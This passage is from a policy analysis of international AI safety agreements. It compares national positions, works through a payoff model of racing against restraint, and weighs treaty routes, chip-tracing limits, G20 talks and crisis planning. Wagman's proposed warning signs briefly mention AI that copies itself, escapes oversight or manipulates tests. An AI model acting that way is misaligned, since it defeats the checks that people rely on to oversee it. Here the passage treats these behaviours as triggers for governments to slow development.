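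Governments also disagree because a delay would help some of them and hurt others. Suppose the American lead is 12 months, the low end of Trump's estimate. A six-month pause by American companies alone would cut the lead to six months, while a verified pause by both countries would leave it at 12. Trump's argument about the lead is therefore much weaker against a verified joint pause than against a unilateral one. But a joint pause is the option China has most reason to refuse, because it would keep China in second place while the chip controls continued. Stronger evidence of danger might make both governments willing to give up more for safety, but it wouldn't change which of them gains from a delay.

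Distrust of inspection would remain an obstacle even if both governments feared the same disaster. The United States keeps its threshold secret and suspects China of copying its models. China remembers that the last talks about AI's dangers were accompanied by export controls. Allegations in November of spying and chip smuggling involving Nvidia can only have made this distrust worse. Washington accepts outside scrutiny of its companies in principle, since the Joint Commitment requires independent auditors, but it objects to international regulators. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who inspects the companies and who reads the reports.

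The fourth difference is capacity. A government may believe the warnings, gain nothing from delay and have no secrets to protect, yet be unable to carry out its duties because it has no laboratory or trained staff. Money and access would solve much of this problem but would do little about American distrust of China.

A government's stated reason for objecting to a requirement may not be its real one. A government that fears inspection, for example, may find it easier to say that the danger is unproven. Negotiators can learn more by asking what would change its mind. If neither better test results nor an offer of equipment would, the real objection is probably about rivalry or secrecy.

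### Where the positions overlap

In the table, "endorsers" means the countries that endorsed the September call. India has no row because its position on most of these points is unclear. National priorities overlap most on incident reporting, where even the United States and China have agreed to a channel.

| | Testing | Incident reporting | Thresholds | Inspection | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
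| United States | Voluntary federal access; company-hired auditors | Channel with China; main duties are in state law | Classified, for hacking ability | Private auditors; opposes global regulation | Refuses |
| China | Recommended for frontier risks; may exchange methods with the US | Channel with the US; supports early warning | Recommends graded risk levels | Wants a central UN role; has made no clear offer of inspections | No public commitment |
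| EU | Required for the most capable models | Required within 2 to 15 days | Training compute, plus tiers set by companies | Regulator can demand information and access to models | Can recall a model; no general slowdown |
| Britain | Wants independent assessment | Wants developers to report | Technical standards due from AISI | Wants independent experts to check companies | Not among its four proposals |
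| Endorsers | Want mandatory tests before deployment | Want governments to share serious cases | Want states to meet when AI crosses them | Want an institution that makes verification possible | Not among their three demands |
| Developing countries | Many need laboratories and staff first | Many need a reporting office first | No common position | No common position | No common position |
| **Overlap** | Broad support for testing, but not for making it compulsory | **Widest: some form of warning about serious incidents** | Levels of risk are widely accepted; no level is shared | Outside checks at home, but no shared inspectors | None |

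## Ways to reach agreement despite the differences

Governments with different priorities can still accept the same rules if each expects to do better inside an agreement than outside it. A small worked example shows when two rivals would both expect that.

### When being careful pays

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each either race or be careful, which means holding models back until their safeguards work. The table shows how much A values each outcome, in invented points. B's points follow the same pattern.

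| What the states do | A's points without inspection | A's points with inspection and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| A is careful and B races | 0 | 0 |
| A races and B is careful | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |

Without inspection, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing earns it 8 points instead of 6 if B is careful, and 3 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 points each, when they would have got 6 each if both had been careful.

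Now suppose the two states sign an agreement. Inspectors catch half of all cheating, and a state caught racing while its rival kept its word loses 6 points, for example through sanctions. This lowers the expected payoff of racing against a careful rival by 3 points, to 5. A now does better by being careful if B is careful too. If B races, the agreement has collapsed, no penalty applies, and A still does better by racing.

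A therefore has to be fairly sure that B will be careful. If A puts the probability of that at q, being careful is worth 6q to A and racing is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so being careful is better only if q is above 75%. If inspectors caught 90% of cheating, the threshold would fall to about 47%, so better inspection reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other.

Other countries could reduce it further. Suppose the countries that make AI chips cut off any state they caught racing, even if its rival was racing too. If the average penalty were more than 3 points, each state would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. Even without a penalty, the result could change if both governments came to fear that a state racing alone might lose control of its own models. They might then value racing alone at 5 points.

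The model treats the two states as equals, although the United States is ahead, and as single decision-makers, although companies do most of the racing. It also assumes each state chooses only once, while real governments choose repeatedly and can cheat a little at a time. Repetition usually encourages cooperation, because a state that cheats loses its rival's cooperation later, but it doesn't help if cheating once could win a permanent lead.

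The model also treats inspection as free and free of false accusations. If inspectors wrongly accused a careful state 20% of the time, being careful would be worth 4.8 points, less than racing, and the agreement would fail even though both sides wanted it. Nobody knows the real values either. If a government thought racing alone was worth 20 points, deterring it would take a penalty of more than 28 points, at the same 50% chance of being caught.

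### Six routes to an agreement

Governments could combine these routes.

| Route | How it works | Best argument | Main weakness | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states first | Willing governments adopt common standards and others join later | They can start now | They control little frontier development | Rules against money laundering |
| United States and China first | The two agree on limits, then bring in others | They hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers | Either can block it, and other states have little say | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
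| A UN agency | A permanent body writes standards and inspects | Every state can have a seat | It would take years and depend on the great powers | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Developers first | Companies agree on rules and states make them law | Companies know the models best and can agree quickly | They may choose rules that cost them little | Company safety policies that shaped laws in California, New York and the EU |
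| Conditional access | Only those who comply can sell in members' markets or buy chips | Outsiders gain something by complying | Rivals may see it as economic warfare | Trade bans in the ozone treaty |
| Help with capacity | States that join receive equipment, training and testing | It offers many governments what they put first | It does little to persuade the leading powers | The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries |

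### Starting with willing governments

Britain and Canada have started on the first route. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* describes plans to develop compatible security standards, coordinate some tests, explore staff exchanges and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Britain also coordinates the international network of AI institutes, a role the UK Government announced in December 2025. A European plan, CFG's *AI preparedness*, recommends that the EU work with "bridge powers" (Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India) and promote its Code of Practice as a global baseline.

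The hope is that other countries will copy the first members. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, finds that this has not yet happened with the EU's AI rules. Many countries that seemed likely to copy them have moved away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China.

International cooperation against money laundering has been more successful. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. The task force publishes lists of places with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those places as riskier. But its founders included the United States and controlled much of the world's banking. A coalition without the United States and China would control little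 of the world's AI computing power, so exclusion from it would hurt much less.

The network of AI institutes could also become the basis of a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and each developer's security and management, and the institutes could jointly pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

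The reviewed proposals set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster that needs 29 days to reach the higher figure would reach the lower one in about four minutes. Some proposals add further levels. In one, only a joint international laboratory would be allowed to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody would be allowed to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The power to pause depends on tests that often give unclear answers, so the treaty would have to specify whether the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous or the developers must prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe one researcher who wants tests that could persuade officials of the danger, and two others who want developers to prove safety. Suppose auditors examine ten models and find two clearly dangerous, three clearly harmless and five uncertain. The institutes would pause two models if they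 had to prove danger, but seven if the developers had to prove safety. Washington would probably object to either rule, because foreign institutes would help decide whether an American company had to pause.

Governments can work in different groups for different purposes. In 2024 the researcher Kristina Fort compared three groups in which AI safety institutes could help set standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, those countries together with China, and all countries. She thought the three could work in parallel. For example, the smallest group could share sensitive test methods while the largest agreed on a common form for incident reports. Keeping the groups' standards compatible would be difficult, and she would leave that task to the institutes because they would take part in all three.

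### Starting with the United States and China

The closest precedent for a deal between rivals is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in August 1967, during the Cold War. It is a limited precedent, though, because the treaty mostly restrained other countries and both superpowers kept their weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the two states that wrote it.

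*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that doesn't require the two governments to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired a group on risk at the Financial Action Task Force, argues that this can work because both would lose from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps cause a biological disaster. She thinks they should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should move.

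The two sides would agree on warning signs in advance. Wagman suggests rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual increases in computing. If the signs showed a danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying, which is the change between the second and third columns of the payoff table.

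Her approach seems the most realistic of the proposals for these two countries, but it leaves the hardest choices open. A state can see a rival's new data centre from space but can't see how much research AI does inside the rival's laboratories, so the pact would need to start with signs that outsiders can check. Negotiators would also have to specify which development steps would stop, because "slow development" could mean anything from cancelling a training run to holding an extra meeting.

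A much stricter plan came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Their limits are:

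- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers need approval and monitoring to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

People could keep using existing models, but the ban on new ones would cover models far below the frontier. The researchers estimate that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the limit.

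The chip limit fits the upper threshold better than the lower one. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A violator could link 100 such clusters, at a cost of about $50 million, and reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if the connections between them were fast enough. Inspectors would therefore have to trace chips from the factory as well as look for large buildings.

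Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since better methods could make the limits ineffective. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre. A government could also use the same powers against scientists it dislikes.

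The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse, and they admit that the political will doesn't exist. A government might agree with them if it put the chance of extinction at 10%, but it would not if it put the chance at one in a million. Negotiators could still use the draft's clauses on tracing chips for a much milder agreement.

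### An atomic energy agency for AI

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but most states had no general duty to accept its inspectors until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. If an AI agency proposed in 2026 took the same 17 years, it would begin general inspections in 2043.

The nuclear bargain is also a poor model for AI. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and received help with peaceful nuclear technology, while the five recognised nuclear powers have no duty to open all their nuclear sites. An AI agency built the same way would inspect countries with no frontier developers and exempt the United States and China.

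Inspectors can also miss what a state doesn't declare. Before 1991 the IAEA mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. The agency later gained wider rights of access in states that agreed to them. If it finds a serious breach, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. A UN agency for AI would probably depend on the same council.

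The agency's safety work is easier to copy. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that having an agency where governments could negotiate helped. An AI body could start by receiving incident reports and comparing test methods. This work would be useful even if the great powers never let the body inspect a data centre.

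### Letting developers go first

Companies can agree across borders faster than states can. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* shows that companies from the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Seoul commitments by the summit's opening day.

King Charles III hosted a more recent attempt at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles and that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes executives from those companies attending the launch but doesn't mention signatures, so it is unclear how formally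 each company committed.

The principles include a shared and "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". No laboratory could test whether a company has met that standard, and The National reports that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. The minimum standards that six American companies are due to agree by the end of January will be a better test of this route. If those standards specify attempts, budgets and pass marks for tests, legislatures could copy them into law.

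Legislators should copy a dated version of the companies' document into law, so that the companies can't weaken the law by editing the document later. They should also let a regulator reject any part that is too lenient. But rules agreed by American companies would have little appeal to the Chinese government unless Chinese developers had helped to write them.

### Trading access and help for compliance

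Countries have more reason to join an agreement if staying outside limits their access to markets and chips. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports whose production relied on AI from a country that failed certification, and could stop selling it chips. Members of the ozone treaty similarly agreed not to import the chemicals it lists from non-members.

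Market access is a strong incentive to comply only while it is worth more than compliance costs. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in member countries. It would accept tests that cost $200 million to keep that $5 billion. If the rules made it hold back its models everywhere, at a cost of $6 billion a year, it would do better to leave the members' markets. A coalition that includes more large economies can therefore demand more.

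Controlling access to advanced chips gives a coalition more influence than controlling access to markets, because few companies can make the best chips. But the United States already restricts China's access for reasons of rivalry, and it has not offered to relax the controls in return for safety inspections, so the controls give China no reason to comply with safety requirements. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to name its conditions and be ready to sell when China met them, which would mean giving up some of the advantage the controls are meant to protect.

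Help is likely to work better than threats with poorer countries. The ozone treaty's fund has paid developing countries to replace harmful chemicals since the early 1990s. An AI fund that gave 100 countries $10 million a year each for a testing and reporting office would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the $527 billion that Wilkinson and colleagues cite as an estimate of spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

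Donors could pay each year's share once the office is working, since money alone doesn't create trained staff. They should also decide which help is safe to give. Training evaluators adds little risk, but free access to a large computing cluster could help a state build the kind of model the agreement is meant to control.

### Britain's G20 compact

Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is the closest thing to an active negotiation among large economies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" in September. As of early December, Britain appears to have published only Burnham's four broad principles, not a text of the compact. Enikos, relaying Politico's report, says that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham's team was still working on the principles the weekend before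 he presented them.

Nobody expects a separate session on AI at this month's Miami summit. The leaders' representatives usually settle the outline of the next summit's agreement in their first meetings, in December or January and again in March. Britain first wants agreement on technical standards. Some in the government see this as the first of two steps, with AI companies largely overseeing the standards themselves. The second step would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

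Britain also has to work around what the G20 has already agreed. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the US would press members not to create new oversight bodies. Within days, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), every member, including Britain, China and the EU, had backed US-led principles that favour existing regulators, and rules that address demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms.

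A threshold that takes effect before a model has hurt anyone is hard to reconcile with a preference for rules based on demonstrated harms. Britain could argue that a completed attack in a simulation demonstrates a danger, and propose that existing regulators apply the standards rather than a new one. Both ideas are reasonable, but the G20 works by consensus, and Washington could still reject them.

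The names may also cause confusion. G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces another text from the September meeting, a voluntary pledge about hiring workers and training them to use AI. The pledge contains no safety requirements and is unrelated to Burnham's compact.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead but needs the support of the United States and China. A Labour MP told Politico that neither government knows what Britain wants from the G20. Britain could at least answer that complaint by publishing a draft with a few testable standards. If either government refused the draft, Britain could offer the same text to the countries that endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call, but the agreement would then be among like-minded states.

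### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. In their view, a crisis briefly weakens opposition, and people who have prepared can act before that opposition returns.

Three past crises differed in how much international reform followed. After the financial crash of 2007–08, the G20 became the main economic forum and governments agreed on stricter rules for banks. One of these resembles a capability threshold, because a bank whose score for global importance passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules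 followed because no institution was ready to make them. COVID-19 killed millions but led to few lasting arrangements for handling other threats that cross borders.

They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most useful when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, experts in the field already have authority, and an institution is ready to act. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet the first two conditions. If an AI agent shut down American hospitals and investigators couldn't tell whether it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory or a Chinese official had sent it, Washington would be more likely to retaliate than to negotiate.

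Three cases can't show how often crises lead to good rules. The ozone treaty is also a partial exception, because governments signed it in 1987 after scientists discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica, not after mass deaths. Similarly, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model brought the United States and China back to talks in 2026, although no one had died. But those talks have produced only an incident channel, so Wilkinson and colleagues may still be right about binding limits.

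Waiting for a crisis would be reckless, because the worst ones might leave nobody able to negotiate afterwards. Preparing for one takes few resources. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements. Negotiators would settle the main duties and wording in advance, in separate parts that can fit different emergencies. For example, a draft amendment to cut HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted one in Kigali in 2016.

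For AI, officials could draft these parts now:

- a duty to warn affected countries within a set number of hours, with a form and a list of contacts
- a temporary ban on the kind of test or deployment that caused the harm
- a procedure for shutting down or restricting a model that several companies host
- a joint team of investigators, with the access and secrecy rules they would work under
- a list of the tests a model must pass before it returns to use

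Governments should rehearse these parts as well as draft them. The WannaCry attack exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, hadn't installed the update. An agreement could likewise fail if nobody has practised it. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, since most now only advise and test.

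### States and developers that stay outside

Some states will refuse every route to agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So an agreement can start with a few members, but it will soon need more.

Having the treaty take effect only once enough countries have joined would make it easier for the first members to join. The ozone treaty came into force only after at least 11 states had joined, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the listed chemicals. An AI treaty could instead set a minimum share of computing power. By the UN panel's figures, all countries except China together hold about 85% of the power in the largest AI supercomputers, so any requirement above 85% would need both the United States and China. Neither would be bound before the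 other, which removes the worst outcome in the payoff table, at least on paper.

Such a condition also gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because some of the named states that must ratify it have not done so. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the lighter duties, such as incident reporting, from the start and delaying only the heavier ones until the condition is met.

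A developer might also move to a country outside the agreement. It would still need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and customers, so members could refuse to sell it new chips, rent it computing power or buy its models. Scher and colleagues propose that, if this failed, the coalition should disrupt the development of superintelligence. They see this as necessary for a ban on something that could kill everyone, but sabotage or an attack could start a war. Such measures would be far out of proportion to a breach of a testing rule, and a treaty on graded requirements should rule them out.

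Open weights are harder to deal with, because a developer outside the agreement can publish a model that people in member countries can download within minutes. Members could require cloud companies and model-sharing sites to refuse large models that nobody has tested. That would keep most businesses from using them and make the biggest ones harder to run at scale. It wouldn't stop a criminal who downloads a smaller model from a file-sharing network and runs it on his own chip.

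Members can still prepare for such a release. If open models are about seven months behind the frontier, a dangerous ability that testers find in a leading model in January could be available to anyone by August. Testers could immediately alert software makers, hospitals and power companies, who would then have those months to fix the flaws the model can exploit. For biological dangers, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers in the same period.

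The seven months are an estimate, and a single unexpected release could eliminate that time. An agreement that included the main publishers of open models, many of which are Chinese, would give more reliable protection. Publishers in the agreement would have to test each model before releasing its weights, and withhold the weights if the model crossed a dangerous milestone. In return, members could promise not to shut tested open models out of their markets, which would matter to developers who reach foreign customers mainly by giving their models away.
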